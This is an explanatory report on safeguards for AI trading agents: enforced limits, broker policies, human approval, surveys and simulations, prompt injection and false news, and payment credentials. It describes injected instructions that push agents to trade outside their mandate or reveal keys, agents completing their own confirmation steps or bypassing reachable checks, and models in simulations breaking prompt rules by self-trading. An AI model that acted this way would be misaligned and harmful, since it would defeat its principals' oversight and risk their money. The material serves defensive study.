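| Result | | Accepted | Rejected | Sent to a person |

The second order fails because of the position the agent already holds. The bill cannot become law unless the Senate passes it, so a defeat in the Senate would make both positions worthless. The agent can buy up to 363 more contracts before it reaches the $750 limit. Splitting the order would not get around the limit, because the check uses the total.

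The third order stays within every hard limit but would take the day's purchases in that market above $250. The software holds it and asks the principal to approve it. If the principal agrees within 30 minutes, the software runs all the checks again before sending the order, since the account may have changed. The limit price also prevents the agent from paying more than 50 cents if the market has moved.

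### Why enforcement belongs outside the model

Putting the whole mandate in the agent's prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Models in the simulated stock market described earlier sent orders that broke the rules in their prompts. Prompt injection may also override the principal's instructions. Even a model that tries to follow every rule may exceed a limit because it doesn't know the current totals, for example if another copy of the agent placed an order a second ago.

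Code that compares an $806 order with a $750 limit returns the same result every time, whatever the agent has read. Engineers can test it with orders just above and just below each limit.

Some brokers enforce limits on their own servers. Many let agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI agents use to call outside services. *MCP Server*, from the Austrian broker Bitpanda, explains how customers can set daily caps on what an agent buys and sells. The caps apply to the API key, the credential the agent's software uses to reach the account. They hold even if the agent receives a malicious prompt or an instruction to ignore its safeguards.

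Nobody can raise or remove a cap once it applies to a key. The agent can set the cap itself through one of its tools, but a manipulated agent cannot raise it later. If the agent misunderstands the amount when it sets the cap, the customer has to create a new key. The caps are optional, and they limit trading volume instead of risk, so an agent that may buy €100 a day can build up a €3,000 position in a month.

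A confirmation step gives less protection if the agent can complete it alone. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, leaves live trading off by default. Once a customer turns it on, the agent must include an acknowledgement in each order or withdrawal request. A manipulated agent can supply this too, unless the customer's software first shows the request to a person. Kraken also advises customers to set position limits and a list of permitted currency pairs on the API key, where they apply regardless of what the agent decides.

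A check protects the account only if every order has to pass through it. If the checks run on a computer where the agent can run commands and read the file containing the API key, the agent can bypass them and send orders straight to the broker. Only the checking program should therefore have access to the key. Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link browser-based and similar agents give them full control of the account, without any limits. An agent that uses the broker's website as if it were the customer may not be subject to the restrictions built for agents.

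### Total exposure and worst loss

The rejected order in the sample mandate was small, but it would have increased a loss the agent could already incur. With options, an even smaller order can expose an account to a much larger loss.

A put is an option to sell shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. One contract usually covers 100 shares. The seller of the put receives money at the start and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer uses the option.

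Suppose a share trades at $104 and an agent expects it to stay above $100. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95, a combination called a put spread. Together they bring in a credit of $1 per share, or $100 for a contract covering 100 shares. If the share falls below $95, the agent has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so it loses $5 per share minus the $1 credit, or $400 in total.

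An agent with the same view of the market could sell the 100 put without buying the 95 put. The table assumes that this agent also receives $1 per share.

| Share price when the options expire | Put spread | 100 put sold alone |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

In practice, selling the 100 put alone would bring in slightly more than $1, because the agent would not be paying for the 95 put. Its worst loss would therefore be slightly less than $9,900.

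Both trades bring in money at the start, so a cap on spending per order would stop neither. A ban on borrowing would still allow a large loss. The broker could require the agent to set aside $10,000 in cash to pay for the shares, which would keep the account out of debt, but the agent could still lose almost all of that cash.

The agent can also reach the dangerous position in two steps, by opening the spread and then selling the 95 put for $20 a week later. The second order removes the protection and raises the worst loss from $400 to $9,880. But the order is tiny, and a simple check might treat it as reducing risk because it sells something the agent owns. The same exposure can arise by accident if the agent sends the two halves of the spread as separate orders and only the sale fills. Sending them as a single order avoids this.

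To catch such cases, the check must work out what the account would hold after the order and then find the worst outcome. For options on one share that expire on the same day, profit changes in a straight line between strikes, so the code only needs to test a share price of zero and each strike, then check whether losses keep growing as the price rises above the highest strike. For event contracts, it can go through the possible results, as in the Senate vote example.

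The calculation must also include open orders. Otherwise ten waiting orders of $500 could each pass the check when the account has room for only one. Some orders may never fill, so the check should use the worst possible combination of fills.

A daily loss limit cannot replace this calculation, because it takes effect only after money has been lost. If the share closes at $104 and opens the next morning at $80, the agent that sold only the 100 put faces a loss of roughly $1,900 before it can trade. An event contract can fall from 60 cents to zero just as suddenly. Prediction Arena capped each position, but one agent still lost heavily when several related positions settled against it at the same time.

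### Authority that changes with conditions

A principal usually chooses limits after seeing how an agent performs under certain conditions, such as a calm market. Those limits may be too generous in a crash, or after the developer replaces the model. Shajari, who has applied for patents in this area, proposes adjusting the agent's authority as conditions change.

In this design, the principal sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do. Within it, software calculates a current envelope, which is what the agent may do now. The size of the envelope depends on whether earlier tests of the agent still apply. Once a crash begins, a test from a calm market, though still accurate, is no longer good evidence of how the agent will behave, so the software stops counting it and, if the principal's policy requires, shrinks the envelope.

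In the main test of this idea, the ceiling was $30,000 per order and the envelope in a normal market was $10,000. When the market entered conditions the agent's evaluation had not covered, the envelope shrank to $1,000. The agent also lost permission to trade live and could only propose paper trades. It regained its authority when normal conditions returned. The model, its prompt and its tools stayed the same throughout.

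How far the envelope should shrink depends on the policy as well as the facts. In another test, Shajari gave two policies the same information. The cautious one cut the maximum order to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

An order may still be waiting in the queue when the envelope changes, and the new limits may forbid it. The software therefore gives each envelope a version number and records it on every approval. In Shajari's illustration, the software approves and queues an order under version 41. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit shrinks and version 42 takes effect. The last check before the broker compares the two numbers and rejects the order because they differ, so the agent has to request approval again under the new limits.

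The version number changes only when the envelope does, so irrelevant changes don't cancel the agent's orders. In one test, changing a dashboard's color theme left earlier approvals valid.

All these tests ran on a simulated broker. In the test of outdated approvals, which used versions 1 and 2, the software refused the old approval without contacting the broker. With a real broker, conditions could change between the final check and the broker's acceptance of the order. Once the broker has accepted the order, issuing a new version number doesn't withdraw it, so the agent's software has to try to cancel it.

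The design also depends on detecting that conditions have changed. Shajari's tests supplied the change in market conditions directly, so they do not show how well software would detect a real crash. The software also responds only to dependencies its designers have listed. If they have not listed a news service that the agent relies on, the envelope will not shrink when that service fails.

Revoking an agent's permission to trade live can itself cause losses, because the agent can no longer sell a falling position and a person would have to do it. Shajari's list of actions has separate entries for cancelling orders and for reducing or closing positions, so a principal could leave those permissions in place while blocking new purchases. The software would have to judge each reduction by its effect on the worst possible loss, because closing some positions, such as the 95 put, makes the account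 much riskier.

### What brokers allow

Robinhood (2026) announced in May that customers could connect their own agents to a separate account and choose how much money to put in it. In September it began offering ready-made agents, built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users can limit how much such an agent trades at a time.

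The separate account limits what the agent can trade with. The agent can still read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions and order history, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. An agent that follows a planted instruction might therefore reveal information about accounts it cannot trade in.

Robinhood turns trade approvals on by default, but customers can turn them off. According to the comparison site Finder, Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents in the summer of 2026. By then it had extended agent trading from shares to options and cryptocurrency. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the amount deposited does not reliably cap the loss if an agent's account permits them.

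Public asks customers to approve a plan of fixed rules instead of approving each order. According to Public's *Agents*, the conversation that produces the plan might go differently if repeated.

A fixed plan can still contain a mistake or become outdated. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*, Public does not warn the customer before each trade, and the plan runs until either of them pauses or ends it. A plan may include money transfers as well as trades. Some plans depend on outside data, so a wrong figure can trigger a purchase that follows the instructions exactly.

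Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Munich-based bank Scalable Capital had opened its platform to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Customers must explicitly confirm every trade and savings plan, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*. Scalable Capital's *Agentic Investing* adds that customers approve orders in the bank's app and that agents never handle payments. Approval in the app is more reliable than approval in a chat with the agent, because the customer sees the order the bank received rather than the agent's description of it.

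Other brokers in Europe are less strict. Bitpanda lets customers either approve an individual order or consent in advance to later ones. The trading platform eToro lets customers fund a separate portfolio for their agent (eToro, *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade*).

*Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Interactive Brokers required customers to approve every order. The company has since introduced an autonomous mode, which it plans to offer to eligible customers of its US, UK, Australian and Singapore companies. In this mode, the agent trades in a separate partition that the customer funds with cash. It can trade shares and options but cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. Interactive Brokers also slows down the agent's orders, and unfilled orders lapse at the end of the day.

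| Broker | What the agent trades with | Approval of orders | What the broker blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate account | Each order by default; the customer can switch this off | Trades in the customer's other accounts |
| Public | The customer's brokerage and cryptocurrency accounts | Once, for the whole plan | Actions outside the plan |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous mode | A separate cash partition | None for each order, after a trial period | Borrowing, short selling and some products |
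| Scalable Capital | The customer's account | Each order, in the bank's app | Payments by agents |
| Bitpanda | The customer's account, within the key's permissions | Each order, or consent in advance | Trades above optional daily caps |

### Should a person approve every order?

Shajari's trading rules distinguish five levels of independence. At the first level, an agent can only observe. At the second it can propose orders, at the third it can place them after approval, and at the fourth it can place them alone within limits. At the fifth, it can also delegate some of its authority to other agents. Scalable Capital keeps agents at the third level, while Interactive Brokers now allows the fourth.

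A person who must approve each order can catch mistakes that pass every numerical check. For example, an order for the wrong company with a similar name may be the right size and in a permitted market. The customer may also have information the agent lacks, such as that they need the money next week. Once a trade has gone through, the customer usually cannot undo it. For someone who trades a few times a month, checking each order takes very little effort.

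Asking the owner to approve each order becomes impractical when an agent trades often. In the tournament that Barton and colleagues described, each agent made a decision about every five minutes, or about 288 a day. If one decision in ten led to an order, the owner would have to answer about 29 requests a day, many of them at night. eToro (2026) warns that automated strategies can act many times per second, and that losses can build up faster than the customer can intervene. By late September, Robinhood's platform was handling nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, according to Roberts, though that total may include requests for data as well as trades.

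Delay can also reduce profit. In the earlier example, the agent expected to earn 5 cents on each 60-cent contract. If the price rises by 3 cents while the request waits, three fifths of that expected profit is gone. A pre-trade check adds almost no delay. In Shajari's timing tests, checking whether a request was permitted took about half a microsecond, though the tests used a version of the software designed for computer security and left out the time needed to contact a broker.

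People may also stop reading the approval requests. In a comment on Interactive Brokers' *Talk to Your Portfolio*, one customer who had used Claude to prepare orders for 42 stocks asked for a single button to submit them all. Such a button would make it easy to approve all 42 orders without examining any.

A simple calculation shows when a review is worth the time. Let e be the chance that an order contains a serious mistake, d the chance that the reviewer notices it, L the loss this would prevent, and c the cost of the reviewer's time. Reviewing pays when

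e × d × L > c

Suppose one order in 100 contains a serious mistake, the reviewer catches half of these mistakes, and each review takes a dollar's worth of time. Reviewing is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $200. If the reviewer is tired and catches only one mistake in ten, that threshold rises to $1,000. Asking for more approvals can tire the reviewer and make each one less useful.

This supports requiring approval only for large or unusual orders. Shajari's sample rules require approval for orders above $20,000. The threshold should apply to the total over a period, as in the sample mandate, because otherwise an agent could avoid review by splitting a large order into small ones.

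Another approach is to require approval at first and drop the requirement later. Before Interactive Brokers lets an agent trade alone, the customer has to approve and submit at least ten of its trades, worth $100 or more each, over two weeks. The customer learns how the system works but finds out little about rare mistakes. An agent with a 2% chance of making a serious error on each order has an 82% chance of completing ten orders without one (0.98¹⁰).

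Orders that reduce the worst possible loss are good candidates for exemption from approval. If the agent needs approval to sell a falling position at 3 a.m., the position may keep losing money until the customer wakes up and sees the request.

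## How well do the limits in use work?

Rules written in ordinary code reliably stop the orders they cover, but many market agents have few of them. The most common rules cap the size of an order rather than the loss it could cause. Checks on the information behind an order are even rarer. In a survey of 26 options-trading systems, none verified where its news came from.

### Safeguards in agents that trade options

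Options are a hard test of limits because a small order can create a very large possible loss, as with the put spread that loses its protective half. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined the options agents that brokers, researchers and independent developers had published. They screened 765 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 215 met their definition of an options agent. Most of the 215 were new and little used, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around a single programming contest.

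Wang and Saxena scored 26 systems in depth. These included every broker interface they found for agents, both academic systems, and all seven open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars. They added nine less popular projects to cover a wider range of designs.

Each system was scored on 18 safeguards. Seven guard against mistakes an agent can make without any attacker, such as failing to work out the largest possible loss. The other eleven guard against attacks and include checks on news sources, limits on orders and a kill switch. A safeguard got full marks only if code, settings or the platform's policy enforced it outside the model. It got partial marks if it was optional, if it depended on the model following an instruction, or if the agent could clear it alone.

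| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade with no mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | Verify sources or market data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Popular open-source projects | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Less popular projects | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
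| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 0 |

Pre-trade limits are less common in widely used systems than among all 22 systems, 10 of which enforce them. Only 4 of the 15 broker interfaces and popular projects enforce one. The other six are among the less popular projects, which Wang and Saxena picked for how they were designed.

An agent that sells calls, which are options to buy shares, without owning the shares can lose an unlimited amount. Four of the 13 systems that allow this cap the size of orders, but even a single contract carries that risk. A check on the worst possible loss would block the order, but only 4 of the 22 systems that can trade calculate that loss and enforce a limit on it.

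Approval steps are often missing or weak too. Of the 17 systems that can trade without a person, ten have no approval step. The other seven have one that the agent can complete itself, that is off by default, or that a setting can remove. For example, the broker tastytrade's interface requires a test run before each order, but the agent that requests the test run can also confirm the order.

Only three systems require a person to approve every order in every configuration. Two of them, from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, still allow orders that can lose an unlimited amount if the customer's account has permission for such trades. The customer sees that the order brings in a small payment and has to notice the risk of unlimited loss before approving it.

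The worst case therefore depends heavily on the broker. Two open-source projects, tasty-agent and schwab-mcp, send orders to sell options without checking whether the account holds anything to cover them. The same code can cause a limited loss in one account and an unlimited loss in another. Alpaca, a broker popular with developers, rejects uncovered options from every customer, which also protects people whose agents have no checks. If the other brokers applied this rule to agents, none of the eight broker interfaces would allow unlimited losses, though large losses would still be possible, as with the cash-backed put in the previous section.

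The two systems with the most fully enforced safeguards, eight each, had zero and three stars on GitHub. No broker interface fully enforced more than three safeguards. Lumibot, a trading platform with over 2,000 stars, fully enforced none of the 18 but got partial marks on 17. Most of those partial marks were for instructions to the model or settings that the user could turn on.

### What documentation cannot show

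These scores describe the agents' published designs, not their behavior. A limit that a broker enforces on its servers but does not mention would count as missing, and a documented limit that a user has switched off would count as present. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent, so the 13 systems show what could happen but give no estimate of how often it happens.

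Documents can also contradict each other or go out of date. Robinhood's help page describes agents buying options, while the description of its order tool also covers some ways of selling them. The survey used the tool's description, and it also lists Interactive Brokers as requiring approval for every order, which is not true of the autonomous mode described earlier.

An earlier review found gaps between trading systems' papers and their code. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) rated 15 academic systems based on their papers, then checked the code of the seven whose code was public. The paper and code ratings agreed in 39 of 63 cases. The code was rated worse than the paper in three cases, all involving QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss that the released code does not contain.

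In the other 21 cases the code scored better, but in ten of them this was because the released programs cannot send orders to a broker. That advantage disappears once someone connects a program to a brokerage account. None of the seven programs enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, for example, the stop-loss is a number that the model writes in its report, and no code acts on it.

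There is also reason to be cautious about borderline scores in the options survey, because a language model helped to score 13 of the 26 systems and there was no second human scorer. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the academic systems separately for their review, it disagreed with the human experts on 53% of the ratings.

### Checks and reminders in a simulated market

Nandi and colleagues tested limits by running agents with and without them in 1,680 simulated sessions, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the model made a decision every minute. Some sessions had pre-trade checks, and some had a one-sentence reminder about conduct in the prompt. The researchers then used surveillance rules to look for suspect patterns in the orders.

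The only alerts came from market making, in which the model posts offers to both buy and sell, and all of them were for the model trading with itself. The table compares market-making sessions without checks to those with the full set of checks. The figure for trades is the smaller of the amounts bought and sold, measured in lots, the simulator's unit of quantity.

| Model | Reminder | Checks | Sessions with self-trades | Average two-sided trades |
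|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | No | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | No | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The reminder prevented most of Sonnet's self-trades. Across matched sessions, the drop in Sonnet's overall trading was small enough to be due to chance. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, but adding it reduced Haiku's trading by 2.8 lots per session, or about a fifth. Haiku also gave a reply that the simulator could not read in 45 of 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with 4 of 360 without it. A sentence that improves one model's conduct can make another model worse at its job, so a developer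 who changes models needs to test the prompt again.

The checks removed every self-trade but reduced Sonnet's two-sided trades by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. Most of this reduction probably came from rules unrelated to self-trading. Of the 89 orders the checks rejected, 63 would have left Sonnet with offers at too many different prices. Another 16 would have traded with its own offers, and 9 exceeded a cap on the total size of its waiting orders. A check that blocked only self-trades would probably have reduced trading less, but it would not have guarded against the other patterns.

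These results come from two models by one developer, one wording of the reminder and a very simple market. They give reason to measure how much a limit reduces an agent's performance, but they are weaker evidence of how large the reduction will be for another agent.

An experiment in *OpenPM* suggests that models can follow simple numerical limits without help. Five models were told to hold at most 20 companies and put at most 10% of the money in any one of them. None of the 90 portfolios they proposed broke either limit, although 24 reached the 10%. The software also limited positions in shares that were hard to trade. The models could not see those limits, and the software had to cut positions to meet them in 37 of the 90 portfolios. The researchers still kept the checks for the visible limits, because other models, or the same models under stricter limits, might not comply.

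### What limits cost ordinary traders

Nandi and colleagues also tested the checks on trading programs that follow fixed rules, which makes each limit's drawbacks easier to see. One limit capped a trader's waiting orders on each side of the market at a multiple of the quantity usually available at the best price.

With the cap at twice that quantity, two programs that bought shares gradually were almost unaffected. A patient market maker traded 31% less, but its profit did not change detectably, so the drop in volume overstated the harm. A large market maker lost no volume under the cap alone, but lost 9% of its volume when a second rule also restricted traders that cancel most of their orders.

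Halving the cap had much larger effects. It shut out both of these market makers almost entirely, and the programs buying shares completed 8 and 20 percentage points less of their orders. A principal can catch such effects by testing a proposed limit on the agent's normal trades before enforcing it.

Surveillance has drawbacks as well, because someone has to investigate every alert. The fixed surveillance rules raised no false alerts in 500 sessions of legitimate trading. A classifier that Nandi and colleagues trained to recognize manipulation wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by the large market maker. It also caught manipulation that the fixed rules missed, so a broker has to weigh the extra detections against the false alerts.

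### Why zero alerts do not prove good conduct

With the checks on, Sonnet triggered no alerts, but it kept sending orders that would trade with its own offers, and the checks rejected 16 of them. The surveillance rule flags completed self-trades, and the checks reject any order that would produce one, so the alert can't go off even if the agent keeps trying to trade with itself.

The same thing happens with numerical limits. Suppose a check keeps an agent's waiting orders at or below 20 lots in total, and a surveillance rule raises an alert only if they reach 30. Once the exchange accepts an order, it can shrink as parts of it fill but cannot grow, so the total never reaches 30. Nandi and colleagues prove that such an alert can never go off when the check's limit is below the alert's threshold. A count of zero alerts then confirms that the check is working, but it is not evidence of how well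 the agent behaves or how good the surveillance rule is.

Sonnet's record looks perfect with the checks in place, but without them it traded with itself in a third of the sessions that had no reminder. This difference matters when someone loosens the checks or moves the agent to a broker without them.

Rejected orders are more informative than alerts if the software records why it rejected each one, as the trading program in *Beyond Forecasting* does. The program rejects orders that break any of several hard limits, rely on out-of-date information, or involve contracts outside an approved list. An agent whose orders often rely on out-of-date information may have a slow data feed, while one that keeps trying to exceed its position limit may have misunderstood its mandate.

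A short test can also produce zero alerts by chance, even without checks. Haiku traded with itself in 2 of 120 sessions when it had neither checks nor a reminder. At that rate, about 60% of 30-session tests would contain no self-trades.

### How false or hostile text can mislead an agent

Limits on orders matter more if outsiders can influence what the agent tries to do. They can do this through prompt injection, which is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and its information as text and does not always keep them apart. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. An attacker might similarly instruct a market agent to make a trade outside its mandate or reveal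 the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet.

False news can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. If the agent reads that a company is under investigation, its mandate may call for selling the shares. The agent then follows all its rules, and the order is wrong only because the report is false.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested an agent that traded 15 US shares. Hostile instructions changed 14% of its decisions, while false news changed 62%. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, so the rates may be quite different for current models. The agent also had no tools, so the 14% is weak evidence about attacks that try to make an agent misuse its tools.

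Newer models can also act on unconfirmed news. In their review of academic systems, Wang and Saxena gave three models 300 shares in a company and a single unsourced report that it was under investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

The next test used hoaxes that had moved real markets. After two of them, GPT-5.6 Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation. But all three models sold every time after reading a fake press release from 2000. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions after a famous false report from 2013, and it often named the original incident. With one name in the report changed, it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently remembered the hoax instead of judging whether the claim was plausible, so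 a test on well-known hoaxes can make a model look better at spotting false news than it is.

An agent also relies on tools to find out how much money it has and what it owns. In their options survey, Wang and Saxena cite an earlier experiment, TradeTrap, in which false information about an agent's account turned a 0.9% gain into a 61% loss. The share of its capital in use rose from 21% to 647%. A position limit that took its figures directly from the broker would have stopped this long before the loss reached 61%.

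If an agent saves a false report as fact, the report can influence its trades for weeks, even if the website that published it corrects it within minutes. Four of the seven academic programs with released code save memories or documents for later use without checking their contents.

### Detecting bad input or capping the loss

A principal can try to keep false and hostile text from influencing the agent, or limit the damage an order can do regardless of why the agent placed it. Of the 15 academic papers, eight describe partial measures for the first defense, such as having several agents vote or using only selected inputs. None describes a system that records where its news came from and requires a second source before acting. Six papers describe partial ways to contain losses, but none describes firm limits that don't depend on the model's judgment.

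Of the 22 options systems that can trade, 20 enforce none of the survey's seven safeguards for inputs outside the model. Eight of the 26 systems handle unreliable sources by telling the model to be careful, but hostile text enters the same prompt as that instruction.

Bad input is hard to detect because a false report can be worded exactly like a true one. Checking who published it helps, but the real hoaxes in the academic review came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. Wang and Saxena think all of them would probably have passed a check of the source's name alone. Asking for a second source is safer, but it takes time and fails if the second outlet copied the first. Accurate but one-sided text can also lead an agent to take too much risk, and it contains no false statement to detect.

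A cap on losses works whether or not the text the agent reads is true. Under the sample mandate in the previous section, a false story about one bill could cost the principal at most $750. The cap does not make the agent's decision correct, and false stories about several bills could still cost up to $5,000, the total the mandate allows the agent to put at risk.

Wang and Saxena compared the defenses in a simulated market with 400 agents that traded the way the three models had in the tests. The source check let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it, and no second source confirmed the false one. The hard limits stopped an agent from trading after it lost 3% of a full position and kept it from holding more than 300 shares. The automatic halt froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp price drop, without waiting for the model. The table shows the average largest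 fall in the share price with agents based on DeepSeek.

| Controls | After a false headline | During a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits and automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The source check worked perfectly against the false headline but did nothing in the crash, when the agents were reacting to real prices. It also had to work for nearly every agent to be effective. When it failed for a random half of them, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 88% of runs. When the hard limits and the halt were also in place, no run had a fall that large.

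The hard limits were less effective against the headline because they took effect only after an agent had lost money, and many agents had already sold by then. A check on each order's worst possible loss acts earlier, but this experiment did not include one. The halt was fast because it did not involve the model. TradingAgents, the most popular academic system, takes more than four minutes to make a decision, which is too slow for an emergency stop.

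The halt sometimes interrupted normal trading. In an hour without a shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents, which traded more, 2.4 times. A less sensitive setting reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

The 300-share cap reduced trading because the agents already held 300 shares and could not buy more. With the cap and the halt in force, the Gemini agents' trading fell from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per hour. Raising the cap to 600 shares brought their trading back to 9.8% and changed the largest price fall under the hard limits by no more than 0.1 percentage points, so the stricter cap had prevented more than half of their trading while adding almost no protection.

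## What difficulties arise when software holds money and runs for months?

An agent needs a credential, such as a password or cryptographic key, to use the principal's money, and someone who steals the credential may be able to get around the limits on the agent's orders. Over months, an agent also runs up a large bill for its model and is likely to encounter problems that are rare on any single day.

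### Giving an agent access to money

A principal can connect the agent to a brokerage account, give it a cryptocurrency wallet, or sign an instruction that lets it make certain purchases.

| Type of access | What the principal can revoke | What is irreversible | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokerage login or API key with limited rights | The login or key | Completed trades, in most cases | Trade within the key's permissions and read the data it gives access to |
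| Simple wallet with its own key | Nothing; the principal has to move the money to a new wallet | Confirmed transfers | Take everything in the wallet |
| Payment credential tied to a signed instruction | The card or account behind it; the instruction also expires | Depends on the payment method | Make purchases the instruction allows, with the agent's key as well |

A thief can profit from a stolen brokerage key even if the key cannot withdraw money. Suppose the thief buys 1,000 nearly worthless event contracts at 2 cents each, offers them for sale at 40 cents, and uses the stolen key to make the victim's account buy them. The account pays $400 for contracts worth about $20, and the thief makes $380 before fees. This works best in a market with few other offers, so a list of permitted markets and a check on prices both help. The exchange also knows who its customers are and may be able to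 freeze the thief's account.

A wallet's private key is a secret number that software uses to sign transfers. The blockchain accepts any correctly signed transfer, even one signed by a thief. In *SoK*, a review of the security of agents that trade and make payments, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that prompt injection could lead a language model to reveal or misuse its key.

A principal can keep the signing key in a separate device that signs transactions without revealing it to the model. A manipulated agent could still ask the device to sign a harmful transaction, so something has to check each request first. Requiring a second person's signature is safer, but Mao and colleagues note that such protections may be too slow for an agent that trades very frequently.

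### Spending limits on the blockchain

The principal can also keep the money in a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain. The principal's key has full control, while the agent's key has limited rights. Suppose the contract lets the agent send at most $500 a day, and only to approved addresses. A payment then works as follows:

1. The agent's software signs a payment request with the agent's key.
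2. The smart contract checks that the key is still valid and the recipient is on the approved list.
3. It adds the payment to the amount the agent has already sent that day.
4. If the total is $500 or less, the contract sends the money and records the new total. Otherwise the transaction fails and no money moves.

If a smart contract limits an agent to spending $500 a day at approved addresses, a thief with the agent's key would need 20 days to move $10,000, and could send it only to those addresses. The principal can revoke the key in the meantime, but cannot recall payments already made. The contract checks only the amount and the recipient, so it would allow the agent to spend $500 on a bad trade.

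Some blockchain exchanges expose an agent's order to other traders before it goes through. If an agent is about to buy a large amount of a token at $1.00, another trader can buy first, push the price up to $1.03, and sell as soon as the agent has bought. This is called a sandwich attack. The agent can set a maximum price, but if that limit is too close to the current price, the purchase will often fail in a volatile market. The agent can also send the order through a private channel, which adds 50 to 200 milliseconds, according to Mao and colleagues. Polymarket matches its orders off the blockchain, so its order book does not have this weakness.

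Olas, a cryptocurrency project, offers trading agents that people own and run themselves. *Turning Probability into Assets*, by an analyst who writes as 0xjacobzhao, describes two of them. Omenstrat makes small, frequent trades on Omen, a prediction market with little money in each contract. Polystrat, which Olas launched in February 2026, trades on Polymarket. Its user describes a strategy in words, and the agent looks for mispriced contracts that will settle within four days.

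Polystrat runs on the user's own computer and has built-in limits. The money stays in a Safe, a type of smart-contract account the user controls, so Olas does not have to hold customers' money. However, the user has to keep the computer secure and the agent running. 0xjacobzhao is more critical of Omenstrat, which lacks live data and systematic risk controls. The share of bets Omenstrat wins has varied widely between types of question.

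### Small payments with x402

A market agent may also need to buy data, such as a detailed weather forecast. x402 is an open standard for such payments, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. Coinbase's *x402* describes the usual sequence:

1. The agent requests the data from a server.
2. The server replies that payment is required and lists the price, the accepted currencies and the address to pay.
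3. The agent's software signs an authorization for the payment and sends the request again.
4. The server checks the authorization, often through a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain for it.
5. If the authorization is valid, the server prepares the data.
6. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
7. The server sends the data and a receipt.

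In the x402 specification's example, the agent pays 1 cent in USDC, a token designed to be worth a dollar. The authorization specifies the payer, the recipient and the amount. It is valid for 65 seconds and contains a random number that the token's smart contract will accept only once. Cloudflare explains that the facilitator does not hold the money. The facilitator also can't change the amount or the recipient without invalidating the signature.

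A thief can therefore do little with a single stolen authorization, but can empty the wallet with its key. The buyer also can't have a bank reverse a payment, because avoiding such reversals was one of Coinbase's aims, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase reveals x402 protocol to enable on-chain payments via HTTP*.

The x402 specification does not cover budgets. The guide *x402 payments* from Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, explains that an agent with a funded wallet can pay for any x402 service without a person's approval. An agent stuck in a loop that pays 1 cent every second would spend $864 a day, so the principal needs to set a spending limit on the wallet itself.

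Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, tested the standard with over 25,000 payment requests on local blockchains and a public test network, and also examined four live services. All five of their attacks worked:

| Attack or fault | Result | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| The server delivers before the payment is final | Up to 5.18% of requests got free service, even with an honest facilitator | Seller |
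| A stranger submits the agent's authorization first | The payment went through, but the server refused to deliver | Buyer |
| A buyer uses the same authorization repeatedly | One live service delivered 248 times for one payment | Seller |
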